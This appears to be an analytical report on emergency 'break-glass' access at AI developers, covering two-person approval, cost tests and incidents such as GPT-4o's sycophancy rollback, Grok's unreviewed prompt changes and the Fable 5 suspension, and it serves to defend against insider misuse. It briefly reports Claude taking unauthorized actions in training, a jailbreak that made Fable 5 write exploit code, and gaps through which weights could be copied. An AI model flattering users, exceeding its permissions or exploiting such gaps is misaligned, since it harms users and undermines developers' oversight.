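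The risk of emergency decryption depends on who ends up with the readable copy. Suppose a key service fails and a model can't start. If an engineer authorises a server to decrypt the weights into memory that no employee can read, she gains nothing she could steal. But if the procedure gives her the key, she can copy the weights whenever she likes, so the developer should treat her request as a request to copy them.

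### One person may stop, two must start

The table roughly matches a pattern in other fields, where one person may stop something dangerous but restarting it takes more people.

*Authority To Operate Equipment*, guidance on running US nuclear plants, describes operators who take immediate safety actions in an emergency without prior approval and then promptly inform their supervisors. Departing from the conditions of the plant's licence requires approval from at least a licensed senior operator, according to *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*, a notice from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Restarting a plant can take much longer. For plants that have shut down with significant performance or operational concerns, NRC (2023) guidance sets out a framework for overseeing the restart, including a charter for an oversight panel.

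Blockchain developers have written the same asymmetry into software. Optimism's *Stage 1 Roles and Requirements*, a specification for blockchain networks that hold users' funds, lets a "Pause Deputy" halt withdrawals if someone finds a bug that would allow theft. The deputy can't lift the pause or reset the mechanism for another use. Only the Guardian, a role held by a security council, can do that, and it can dismiss the deputy at any time. Since a deputy can cause only a temporary halt, the specification lets the Guardian give the role to anyone it considers suitable.

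A pause is temporary, but it can last up to three months in the standard configuration, or six if a pause on one network is followed by a pause on all of them. The system then resumes automatically. This makes sense for a blockchain because it protects users from a council that never gives their money back, but it would be a bad default for a faulty AI model, which would return to service without anyone deciding that it was safe. An AI developer would do better to keep the stop in force until two people lift it.

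The software also has to enforce the restriction on restarting. Any single member of Relay's *Security Council*, which oversees a service for moving funds between blockchains, can suspend a component's right to make withdrawals. The owner of the controlling contract restores that right, and any stricter threshold for doing so is set by policy, which the contract doesn't enforce. A company with a similar arrangement could believe that a restart requires two people when its software would let one person do it.

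The main objection to letting one person stop a service is that stopping it can itself be an attack. *Should pause actions on a smart contract only require a single signature?*, a forum discussion among blockchain developers, begins with a proposal to let any one keyholder pause a service. The person who opened the discussion disagreed with the proposal because a pause at least denies service to users, and an adversary could time it to hurt a particular party. He wanted to require two signatures and keep two signers always on call. One participant replied that anyone should be able to pause the service but that resuming it should take two people, so that the others could undo a rogue member's pause. Another had come to favor requiring two signatures for a pause, as long as the owners could approve it from anywhere at any time.

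Whether one person should be able to stop a service depends on how much harm a short stop would do. An insider could withdraw an AI model on the day of a product launch or while a hospital is relying on it, and restoring the service would not make up for the missed launch or the hours the hospital lost. Still, two people on call could reverse a malicious stop fairly quickly, whereas a harmful model keeps running until someone stops it. For most services, that favours letting one person stop them, with a limit on repeat use. Optimism's rule that the deputy can't pause again until the Guardian resets the mechanism is a good limit because it prevents a saboteur from repeating the attack.

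Limiting what an emergency stop affects also helps. Elem and Talmon (2026) collected 705 blockchain losses and verified the details of 52 emergency interventions in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*. Actions against single accounts or features contained the damage at least as often as pauses of a whole service or network, and were slightly faster at the median. An AI developer could let one engineer withdraw one model but require a second engineer's approval to withdraw all of them.

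Stopping a monitoring system may look just like stopping a service on a control panel, but it lets an insider copy files or run programs unobserved. The developer should check whether an action makes anything possible that was not possible before. Stopping a model does not, but switching off a monitor, a safety filter or an access check does, so the developer should count it as a start even if the control panel labels it a stop. Monitors sometimes cause outages, for instance by blocking every connection after a bad update, and then two people may have to act quickly. They could replace the monitor with a simpler one so that no period goes unrecorded.

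Revoking credentials needs a similar limit. Cancelling one stolen login is among the safest emergency actions, but an insider who can cancel any number of logins could lock out the whole security team and then start copying data.

### A cost test

Reversibility settles the clear cases. For the others, a developer can compare the yearly cost of delay with the yearly cost of misuse. Letting one person act alone pays if

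e × d × c > m × L × (1 − r)

where:

- e is the number of emergencies a year that need the action
- d is the number of minutes that acting alone saves in each one
- c is the cost of each minute
- m is the chance that someone misuses the single-person path in a given year
- L is the loss if that happens
- r is the share of that loss that the developer can recover

The chance m should include only misuse that a second approver would have prevented. If an insider could do the same damage by another route, the emergency path isn't the cause of that risk.

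The numbers in these examples are invented. Suppose a developer needs six emergency rollbacks a year, and skipping the second approval saves 15 minutes each time, worth $50,000 a minute. The benefit is 6 × 15 × $50,000, or $4.5 million a year. If there is a 1 percent chance each year of a malicious rollback that does $20 million of damage, and the developer can recover 90 percent of it, the expected loss is 0.01 × $20 million × 0.1, or $20,000 a year, which is 1/225 of the benefit. Even with one malicious rollback every year, the loss would be $2 million a year, so letting one person approve rollbacks would still save more than it lost.

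Suppose someone needs to copy weights once in five years, perhaps because the data centre that holds them is failing, and acting alone saves an hour. The benefit is 0.2 × 60 minutes × $50,000 a minute, or $600,000 a year. If the yearly chance of theft is 0.5 percent and a theft would lose $2 billion, none of it recoverable, the expected loss is 0.005 × $2 billion, or $10 million a year, almost 17 times the benefit of letting one person act alone.

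It is unclear whether one person should be allowed to switch off a safety filter. With two emergencies a year, ten minutes saved in each, and each minute worth $50,000, the yearly benefit is $1 million. A 2 percent yearly chance of misuse causing $50 million of unrecoverable harm also comes to $1 million. Slightly different guesses would change the answer, so the developer would do better to limit what one person can do, for example by letting them switch to a simpler filter but not run without one.

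Elem and Talmon have published a fuller model for blockchains. The expected cost of an emergency design is

standing cost + Σ Pr(h) × (response time × damage rate(h) + disruption)

where the sum runs over kinds of incident h, and Pr(h) is the probability of each. The standing cost is what an organisation pays for having the emergency power at all, even if nobody uses it, mainly because outsiders trust it less. Suppose a one-person and a two-person design cause equal disruption. The one-person design is then cheaper if the damage it avoids by acting sooner exceeds its extra standing cost. The test above makes the same comparison, but counts only expected misuse as the extra cost. An AI developer whose customers or government would be alarmed to learn that one executive can copy the weights should add something for lost trust.

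Elem and Talmon also found that holders of a fixed set of keys typically contained an incident in about 30 minutes and councils in 60 to 90 minutes, while votes took days to weeks. This suggests that keyholders save 30 to 60 minutes over a council, but some key sets also require several signatures, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of a second approver. Councils contained 54.4 percent of their incidents, compared with 38.0 percent for keyholders. The councils handled only nine incidents and may have had easier ones, but these figures don't support assuming that every minute saved also saves money.

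A company can measure e and d from its own incident records and drills. It can estimate c, the cost per minute, from lost revenue for an ordinary outage, but c is much harder to estimate when a model is harming people. Nobody knows m or L, and r is close to zero for stolen weights.

A clean record is weak evidence that m is low. Ten years without misuse are consistent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a yearly chance as high as 26 percent. In the weights example, the single-person path breaks even at a yearly chance of 0.03 percent, or one theft in about 3,300 years. Showing with the same confidence that the true chance is lower would take about 10,000 years without a theft, assuming the company would notice every one.

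L is no easier to estimate, because a few disasters can dominate the total. Fewer than 50 of the 601 blockchain exploits that Elem and Talmon considered open to emergency intervention accounted for about 80 percent of the losses, so an average from a few ordinary years would be far too low. For stolen weights, L also includes harm to people outside the company, which depends on who has the copy and what the model can do. Lost trust is no better understood, and *Legitimate Overrides*, a forum post presenting the blockchain model, lists the standing cost as an open question.

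Since m and L are so uncertain, it is easier for a developer to reduce the other side of the comparison, the benefit of letting one person copy the weights. If it keeps encrypted copies in a second data centre, nobody has to copy the weights in a hurry when the first one fails. If it always has two approvers on call, acting alone saves a few minutes instead of an hour. Either step removes almost all of the benefit, whatever the true chance of theft.

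## How do AI developers roll back or withdraw a model in a hurry?

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude is a service built around a model, and most emergency changes alter the service and leave the model unchanged. When a user sends a message, the developer's software adds a system prompt, written instructions that users normally don't see. It then looks up which version of the model should answer and sends the text to a group of servers with that version in memory. Smaller AI systems called classifiers may block the request or the answer. In an emergency, an engineer can change any of these parts, and nearly all of them are quicker to change than the model.

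### The parts an engineer can change

Programs request an AI model by name. Requests for "claude-fable-5" failed after Anthropic suspended one of its models in June 2026, according to notices from Netlify, a web-hosting company that passes its customers' requests on to AI developers. The notices appear in Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026). A developer decides which version a name refers to, so it can also move users to an older version without asking them to do anything.

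To roll back a model, the developer must have kept the earlier version and have enough servers to run it for all users. Finding those servers can be difficult. On 10 February 2026, a group of servers running GPT-5.2 for ChatGPT's paying users ran short of capacity. OpenAI moved capacity between tiers of its service, but some of it had incompatible settings and caused further errors until engineers removed it (OpenAI, 2026). The trouble lasted about 105 minutes. This wasn't a rollback, but a rollback can require the same kind of move.

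Routing mistakes are also hard to diagnose. In August and early September 2025, a routing error and two other bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. At the peak, the faults affected 16 percent of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ (2025), a software news site. Each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms, so users' complaints did not point to a single cause. An engineer who reroutes millions of requests in an emergency could add similarly confusing faults to the original one.

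The system prompt is only text, so changing it takes no training or extra servers. Anthropic uses Claude's prompt to fill gaps in what the model knows. In August, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced a notice from the prompt about the June suspension, which happened after Claude's training data ended. But a prompt can't remove what a model learned in training. When a 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter its users, the former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin pointed out that such behaviour is in the weights and can't be reversed by switching features on or off (The Decoder, 2025).

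Some changes to filters are faster than others. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. If the margin is an adjustable setting, an engineer could widen it in minutes, but the classifiers would then block more legitimate work. Training a new classifier takes longer. Anthropic had one ready for Fable 5 within 18 days of the suspension.

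A setting outside the model can make it unavailable. On 17 July 2026, users couldn't select Fable 5 because Anthropic's software wrongly required usage credits for it. Anthropic applied a fix 16 minutes after its first public notice, according to Pingoru's *Anthropic incident* (2026). This was an accident, but a developer could presumably use the same kind of rule to withdraw a model on purpose.

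AI developers don't publish their internal permissions at this level of detail, so the following table is an inference from how these services work.

| Step | Permission the engineer needs | What happens to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt | To edit the live prompt | Nothing |
| Tighten a filter | To change the classifier's threshold | Nothing |
| Send requests to an older version that is already running | To edit the routing rules | Nothing |
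| Start the older version on more servers | To start an approved program with an approved version | The servers load them from storage |
| Withdraw a model | To edit the list of models on offer | They stay in storage |
| Withdraw it from another company's platform | To make the request on the developer's behalf | They stay where they are |

Rolling back or withdrawing a model does not require a person to read or copy its weights. When an older version has to start on more servers, the servers read the weights using their own credentials, and the engineer only has to pick the version from a list. If she can also choose the program that loads it, she could pick one that writes the weights to a place she controls, so permission to roll back would also let her steal the model. An AI developer can avoid this by fixing the serving program in advance, so that in an emergency the engineer can choose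 only the version.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fullest account a developer has given of an urgent rollback caused by a model's behaviour. An update had made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

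- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI begins the release and finishes it the next day.
- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concludes that the model is not behaving as it should. Late that night it changes the system prompt to reduce the harm.
- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI starts a full rollback to the previous version of GPT-4o.
- **Tuesday 29 April:** Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announces that free users are back on the old version and that paying users will follow later in the day.

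The full rollback took around 24 hours, which is longer than people often expect. OpenAI says it went at that pace to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems, which is plausible after the capacity trouble described above. Spending ten minutes finding a second approver would have made the rollback less than 1 percent longer.

Detection took longer still, with more than three days passing between the start of the release and the Sunday night prompt change. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company launched anyway, a decision it calls wrong, because its formal evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version. The faulty update therefore went out without anyone having to evade a review.

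The measures it promised afterwards mostly concern launches. It said it would treat personality, deception and reliability problems as reasons to block a release, add tests for sycophancy, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It made no promises about how fast it could roll back a model next time or who could order the rollback.

The prompt change is the part of this episode that most resembles break-glass access. It happened late on a Sunday night, when a second approver is hard to find. The wording was probably new, since Parakhin's point about the weights means that restoring an older prompt would not have been enough. New wording is riskier than a rollback because a prompt someone wrote that evening goes straight to hundreds of millions of people, whereas an old model has been through testing and months of use. OpenAI does not say whether anyone other than the writer approved the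 prompt.

### Grok, May and July 2025

Two and a half weeks later, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had to explain how an unreviewed prompt had affected Grok, its chatbot that answers users' posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about unrelated subjects.

According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reprinted, someone made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said that the person had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. It did not say when the change was removed, so nobody outside the company can tell exactly how long it was in effect.

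xAI promised three controls. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that outsiders could check every change. It would add checks to ensure that employees could not modify the prompt without review. And it would set up a monitoring team, working around the clock, to catch bad answers that its automated systems missed.

"Circumvented" could describe quite different events, each needing a different fix. The employee might have used an emergency override that xAI kept for outages, in which case the override needs an alert and a narrower scope. If the employee instead had standing access to the live prompt, the review was in effect optional, and that access needs removing. Or a colleague might have approved the change without reading it, in which case xAI needs a better reviewer. xAI didn't disclose which of these happened or who did it. When users asked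 Grok, it answered that a rogue employee was responsible, but a chatbot's answer isn't evidence of what happened.

Taken literally, xAI's promise that employees would be unable to change the prompt without review removes the emergency path, a problem xAI did not address. If Grok started giving dangerous answers at night, the on-call engineer couldn't correct the prompt until a reviewer was available. A more workable rule would let one person restore the last approved prompt or switch the bot off, but require a second person to approve any new wording. Under that rule, whoever made the May change would have needed an accomplice or a careless reviewer, and the on-call engineer could still have undone it alone.

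An earlier incident with Grok also began with a change to the system prompt, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of the non-profit's assessment of AI companies.

Less than two months after the promises, Grok was producing antisemitic replies, praising Hitler and at one point calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI's account this time, quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), runs as follows:

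- **7 July, about 11 p.m. Pacific time:** An update to code that feeds the bot brings back a set of old instructions by mistake.
- **8 July, morning:** xAI notices bad replies and begins to investigate. At some point it tests the instructions piece by piece to find the lines responsible.
- **8 July, about 3 p.m.:** After 16 hours, xAI disables the bot. The hour follows from the two times that xAI gives.
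- **11 July, late evening:** xAI apologises. It says it has removed the old code and restructured the system, and that it is publishing the new prompt.

The lines at fault were instructions to speak bluntly without fear of offending the politically correct, match the tone of the post Grok was answering, and reply in an engaging, human way. xAI concluded that these lines led Grok to prioritize engaging replies over its core values and to reinforce any hate speech already in the thread.

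xAI noticed the problem in the morning and stopped the bot at least three hours later. Tracing a fault to particular sentences takes experiments, but turning the bot off doesn't require knowing the cause. xAI does not explain why it waited, though it may have hoped to repair the bot while it was running. The delay was far longer than a second approval would normally take, and the round-the-clock team that xAI had promised in May did not prevent it.

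Willison pointed out that the line about political correctness appears nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI was copying the prompts to GitHub by hand, and he recommended publishing each one automatically when it goes live. A manually updated copy is a weak safeguard against an insider, because someone who evades review has no reason to publish the change.

xAI was still more open than most of its competitors. The Future of Life Institute recorded in November 2025 that xAI regularly released the full text of Grok's prompts, while OpenAI and Google disclosed none for their most advanced systems. And prompts remained its quick repair tool. In mid-July, Willison (2025) noted, xAI changed them again after Grok 4, its new model, searched the web for its own surname and picked up the "MechaHitler" joke.

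### Prompt changes that pass review

Requiring a second approver would probably have stopped the unauthorized change to Grok in May. It does much less to prevent honest mistakes, as Anthropic found in the spring of 2026. Users had been complaining that Claude Code, its programming tool, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of which changed the model's weights.

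On 4 March Anthropic lowered the models' default amount of reasoning, and it reversed this on 7 April after users objected. On 26 March it released a feature with a bug that made Claude forget its earlier reasoning. The bug got past several human and automated reviews, and Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. On 16 April it added a system prompt line limiting the length of Claude's replies. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests then showed a 3 percent drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line in its 20 April release.

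Here too, the changes were easy to reverse once somebody knew which ones to reverse. The reasoning default stayed in place for 34 days and the prompt line for four. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's prompt, to release risky changes gradually, and to use new tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit. These controls are sensible for ordinary changes, but testing and gradual release take time, so a developer would still need to decide which controls an engineer may skip in an emergency.

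### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

In June 2026 the order to stop came from outside Anthropic, which had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

The US government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

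- **12 June, 5:21 p.m. Eastern time:** Anthropic receives a directive, based on export-control law, to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals anywhere in the world. That evening it disables the models for every customer.
- **12 June, about 8:50 p.m.:** Anthropic posts a status notice about the suspension. IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives the time as 12:50 a.m. on 13 June, which is apparently in UTC.
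- **26 June:** The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations.
- **30 June:** The government lifts the controls on both models.
- **1 July:** Anthropic restores access, 19 days after the suspension.

Anthropic took at most about three and a half hours to withdraw the models, if the notice followed the shutdown. It must have spent some of that time deciding what the directive required. The directive covered only foreign nationals, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so the company cut off everyone. A developer that has already built a way to restrict a model by verified customer or by type of request has more options than stopping the service or leaving it running.

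Anthropic couldn't complete the withdrawal alone, because other companies also offer its models. Amazon's cloud division told its customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to a copy of the notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Someone at Anthropic needed the authority to make that request on a Friday evening, and someone at Amazon had to verify it. A developer and its partners can agree beforehand on whom to contact and how to verify a request.

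The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to check model names, aliases, routing rules and fallback settings for anything that still points to a withdrawn model. An alias is a stand-in name, such as one that always refers to the newest version. It makes updates convenient but can hide from a company which model its software is using.

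Fortune (2026) reported that the directive also covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. However, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was exempt, despite rumours that he had lost access, because his green card makes him a "US person".

An emergency can therefore remove some of the people who would normally respond to it. In the earlier invented example, a request that needed two approvals from a pool of three stalled 10.4 percent of the time. With six equally reliable approvers, it would stall 0.2⁶ + 6 × 0.8 × 0.2⁵, or 0.16 percent, of the time. An order like this one that excluded three of the six would make a stall 65 times as likely. Few companies are likely to have planned for losing half their approvers late on a Friday afternoon.

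It is unclear how much the June directive hampered Anthropic's response. Employees may not need to use a model to switch it off, so a foreign national could perhaps have edited the routing rules without breaching the ban. But repairing the safeguards involves testing a new classifier by sending the model dangerous requests, and the government had prohibited that access. Anthropic does not describe how it divided the work.

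Restarting took much longer than stopping and needed outside consent. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, and government researchers tested the classifier. When it blocks a request, Anthropic's software tells the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. In effect, this permanently rolls back one category of request, while Fable 5 handles the rest. The classifier also interrupts more harmless programming work than before.

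Anthropic obeyed the order but objected in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that a narrow jailbreak should not be cause for recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that other public models could find the same flaws. It also complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had an obvious interest in arguing against the recall, but its later tests support part of its argument because much weaker models could produce the same demonstration. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a fragile truce, so Anthropic has reason to prepare for another order.

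### Later halts in 2026

Later in 2026, two developers halted work before it reached customers. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, reported on 1 September that Anthropic had interrupted part of its training. Later that month, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

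Neither halt needed rollback procedures, because no customers had to be moved to another model. But a paused training run carries a risk that a withdrawn product doesn't. Engineers investigating the run need its saved states, which are model weights, and the pressure to find out quickly what went wrong could lead them to copy those weights somewhere more convenient.

### Who gave the orders

OpenAI uses "we" for every decision in the GPT-4o episode, from launch to rollback. It doesn't say who was on call that Sunday, who could order the return to the older version, or whether the new prompt went through any of the usual checks. Its process for model updates includes trials with a small number of users. OpenAI is very unlikely to have completed such a trial between deciding on Sunday that the model was misbehaving and changing the prompt that night. It has not made public whether the process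 covers prompts.

xAI is the only one of the three companies to have admitted that somebody got around a review, and the person who did so caused the emergency. About the response it has disclosed less. It has not named whoever removed the May change or disabled the bot in July, and it has not explained whether either action needed approval.

The Fable 5 directive came from the US government and concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic made the most far-reaching decision that evening when it concluded that complying meant turning off two models for everybody. Anthropic has not said who made that decision, how many people agreed, or whether engineers skipped their normal procedures to carry it out.

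Without these details, an outsider can't tell break-glass access from ordinary approval done quickly. One engineer could have made OpenAI's prompt change alone, or two colleagues could have approved it within five minutes, and users would have seen the same result. Companies could make the difference clear by saying in each incident report whether anyone used an emergency path and who reviewed it afterwards. This would reveal little to an attacker, and Google has published far more about its override for unreviewed code.

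## What is publicly known about emergency access to model weights?

Operators can roll back or withdraw a model without reading its weights, but some emergencies involve the weights themselves, such as a damaged file, a lost encryption key or a data centre that has to close. Anthropic has announced that two people must agree before anyone gets access to its weights, but it does not explain in its current safety policy what happens when the second person can't be reached.

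### Anthropic's rule and its unpublished caveats

In October 2024, on a page it has since updated, Anthropic (2026) outlined non-binding plans for a stronger set of safeguards called ASL-3. Nobody would keep permanent, high-privilege access to model weights. An employee who needed access would get it temporarily, with as few permissions as possible, after responding to a prompt on a hardware device, giving a justification and getting another employee's approval. This is close to a break-glass procedure, except that the approval comes first. Anthropic did not include an emergency exception, which would only have to drop the approval.

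The plan did cover another kind of emergency, a jailbreak that Anthropic could not fix at once. In that case, Anthropic would adjust the model's prompt to reinforce its safety constraints. Like OpenAI's late-night prompt change in 2025, this would repair the service without changing the weights.

Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The announcement mentions more than 100 security controls, including preliminary egress limits and two-party authorization for access to weights, but does not mention emergencies.

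Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ten notable controls, one of which requires a second employee to approve requests for model weights and other sensitive resources. In a footnote to that control, Anthropic says it has withheld some content for public safety reasons. The withheld text could be an emergency exception, a list of systems the rule doesn't cover, or a technical detail that would help a thief.

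The next report still lists two-party approval, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the cybersecurity blog rud.is. This time Anthropic withheld caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying the six, so readers can't tell whether two-party approval is among them.

ASL-3 is also not designed to stop the people most likely to hold an emergency credential. Anthropic built it to protect against criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, and excludes "sophisticated insiders", defined as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access to them. An engineer with a break-glass login to a server that holds a model fits this definition. The two-person rule still applies to her, but Anthropic does not claim that its safeguards as a whole would stop her.

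Anthropic widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model. It was concerned about large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons, which it thought was more likely to result from a jailbreak than a theft. This argument is fair for amateurs with a chatbot, but weaker for a model that a rival company or a foreign government would pay an employee to copy.

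### What Anthropic would have to report

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has no emergency rule for model weights, but it has a reporting rule that could apply to an emergency. Anthropic commits either to keep to the safeguards it has described or to report noteworthy deviations, including temporary ones, generally in a later risk report.

Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months. If an engineer acting alone copied model weights during an outage the week after a report came out, the public might learn of it half a year later, but only if Anthropic considered the event noteworthy and did not withhold it. Employees would be better placed to ask questions, because at least 200 of them receive the unredacted report and they can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously.

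Anthropic also holds temporary deviations to a lower standard. It promises a strong attempt to ensure that ongoing changes do not significantly increase risk, and expressly contrasts these with temporary ones. The lower standard is sensible for most safeguards, since a filter that is off for an hour lets through harmful answers only during that hour. But an hour of weaker protection for model weights may be long enough for someone to steal them, and the theft could not be undone.

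A company can report only the exceptions it knows about. According to rud.is, a software flag left Anthropic's biological weapons filters off from May 2025 to April 2026 for the outside workers who rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people exchanged some 133 million messages with the models in that time. The flag also stopped the software from logging what the filters would have caught. Anthropic published its February report while the gap was open and disclosed the gap in August. No weights were involved, and a later review found no evidence of concerning misuse, but an emergency override for weights could go unreported in the same way if it disabled its own log.

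Anthropic recommends a much stricter standard for the whole industry. Anthropic thinks that once AI can automate the work of top research teams, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not use it to help cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require controls that apply to everyone, including the chief executive. A permanent override held by an executive would be hard to reconcile with that standard. However, Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

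### The wider public record

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) built a model of a generic AI developer from the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, risk reports, legislation and other public sources. They then looked for control tasks that nobody in the model was responsible for.

They found that developers publish a good deal about enforcement, such as access controls and monitoring, but much less about who sets the policies being enforced. They found no source that identified who maintains the access policy, or who has the authority to pause, restrict or reroute a model. An emergency exception for weights would be part of the access policy, so outsiders who don't know who writes that policy can't know who could add an exception, or whether someone already has.

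Carlucci and colleagues note that these owners may exist but be undisclosed. That caution applies even more to emergency access, since developers have a reason not to publicize ways around their own controls. The large developers probably have private procedures, because their approval software can fail and somebody has to be able to repair it. It is not public whether those procedures give access to the weights or whether they still require two people.

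### From an exemption to a judgement

Standards writers have dealt with the question more openly, but only in one sentence of advice on emergencies in NIST's control for two-person rules. NIST has reworded that advice, as described earlier.

The fourth revision of NIST's catalogue, as reproduced by the security software company Tenable, exempted urgent responses to a public danger from the rule. In the fifth, NIST only asks organisations to weigh the risk of keeping the rule in such cases. It also added that the rule reduces the risk from insiders, and that organisations should consider rotating approvers to make collusion less likely.

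Under the older wording, a company could cite a threat to public safety and skip the second person. Now it has to think the decision through, but NIST still asks it to weigh the risk of requiring a second person, which presumably means delay. NIST's advice on emergencies does not mention the opposite risk, that someone will use the emergency to steal.

Even the older exemption would have covered very little access to model weights. A harmful model that is still running may well threaten public safety, but the immediate response is to stop it, which does not require access to the weights. It is hard to think of a case in which one person has to copy or read the weights within minutes to protect the public.

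### The draft SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the strictest published proposal for protecting weights, repeats NIST's newer sentence word for word and adds nothing to it. It is a preliminary draft, published in March for the non-profit SL5 Task Force. SL5 is the highest of five security levels that RAND, a US research organisation, set out in a 2024 report on securing model weights. It is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The draft compares such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed.

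Several of the draft's rules would shape an emergency:

- Two people must authorize any operation on the weights, and at least one of them must be a custodian, someone with the top level of the developer's own security clearance.
- Two authorized people must be present at all times in a Red Zone, a shielded area where staff can reach protected information. Anyone without the top clearance needs an escort.
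- Weights stay in a Weight Enclave, an isolated network inside a single building. Only tested and cryptographically signed programs run there, and nobody may write and run code interactively.
- Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave. Anything too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media.

Thiergart and colleagues provide no emergency exception to any of these. Their only text on urgent situations is copied from NIST. Their only exception for building-safety codes is to their ban on windows.

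The draft's scope partly explains this. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and leaves the detailed rules for custodians to a companion document. The full standard is meant to build on existing US government requirements. The draft currently has no section on contingency planning, although NIST's catalogue devotes a family of controls to it and the draft lists availability as one of its three security objectives. Its open questions include how to provide backups for network encryptors that block all traffic when they fail.

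As written, the rules would slow the response to some emergencies. All equipment connected to the protected network must be inside a Red Zone, so an on-call engineer could not respond from home. She and a colleague would have to pass through a pair of interlocking doors without any wireless devices, so they couldn't phone for help from inside. If the doors' authentication system failed, they would be locked out, as Facebook's engineers reportedly were in 2021. The government standards for secure rooms that the draft relies on may fill this gap, but a developer would have to check.

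The delay would matter less than it would for a public chatbot, because customers would not be waiting. The draft is mainly for developers close to automating AI research, whose most valuable models work internally on a network with no outside connection. But if one of those models misbehaved at night, somebody would have to be in the building to stop it, so a developer at this level would probably need two cleared people on site around the clock.

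The draft may also leave a loophole. NIST lets each organisation define which commands need two people, and the draft keeps that arrangement, asking only that organisations emphasise operations involving protected models or their keys. A company could leave an emergency restore command off its list and argue that this was one of the risks NIST had told it to weigh. The custodian requirement weakens that argument because it applies to "weight operations" in general. Adding a sentence on emergencies to the draft would settle the question.

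### Which emergencies need the weights, and who has to read them

A developer that knows which emergencies could involve its weights can prepare for most of them so that nobody has to read or copy the weights by hand. No developer has published a list of such emergencies, so the following cases are plausible examples.

The simplest emergency is a damaged copy, where a storage fault corrupts the file and the servers can't load the model. Software can detect this by comparing the file's hash with the one on record, then fetch a copy from another site and check that too. Nobody has to see the weights. A person may have to approve the restore, but she shouldn't be able to choose where the copy goes, because she could send it to herself. The same software could handle false alarms from tamper-resistant chips, which may erase their contents when they detect interference. In an SL5 enclave, fetching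 a copy would take longer, since enclaves at different sites may not be connected by a network and someone would have to bring it on an encrypted drive.

Recovering a lost key takes more care. Developers can encrypt weights and keep the key in a hardware security module, like the one Google's password manager uses. If the module breaks, the weights are unreadable until someone restores the key from a backup. Having an engineer type the backup key into her computer would effectively give her the weights. It is safer to split the key among several people, so that none of them ever holds all of it, and have them load their parts directly into a new module that passes the key only to approved servers. The draft SL5 standard suggests splitting keys in this way to enforce the two-person rule.

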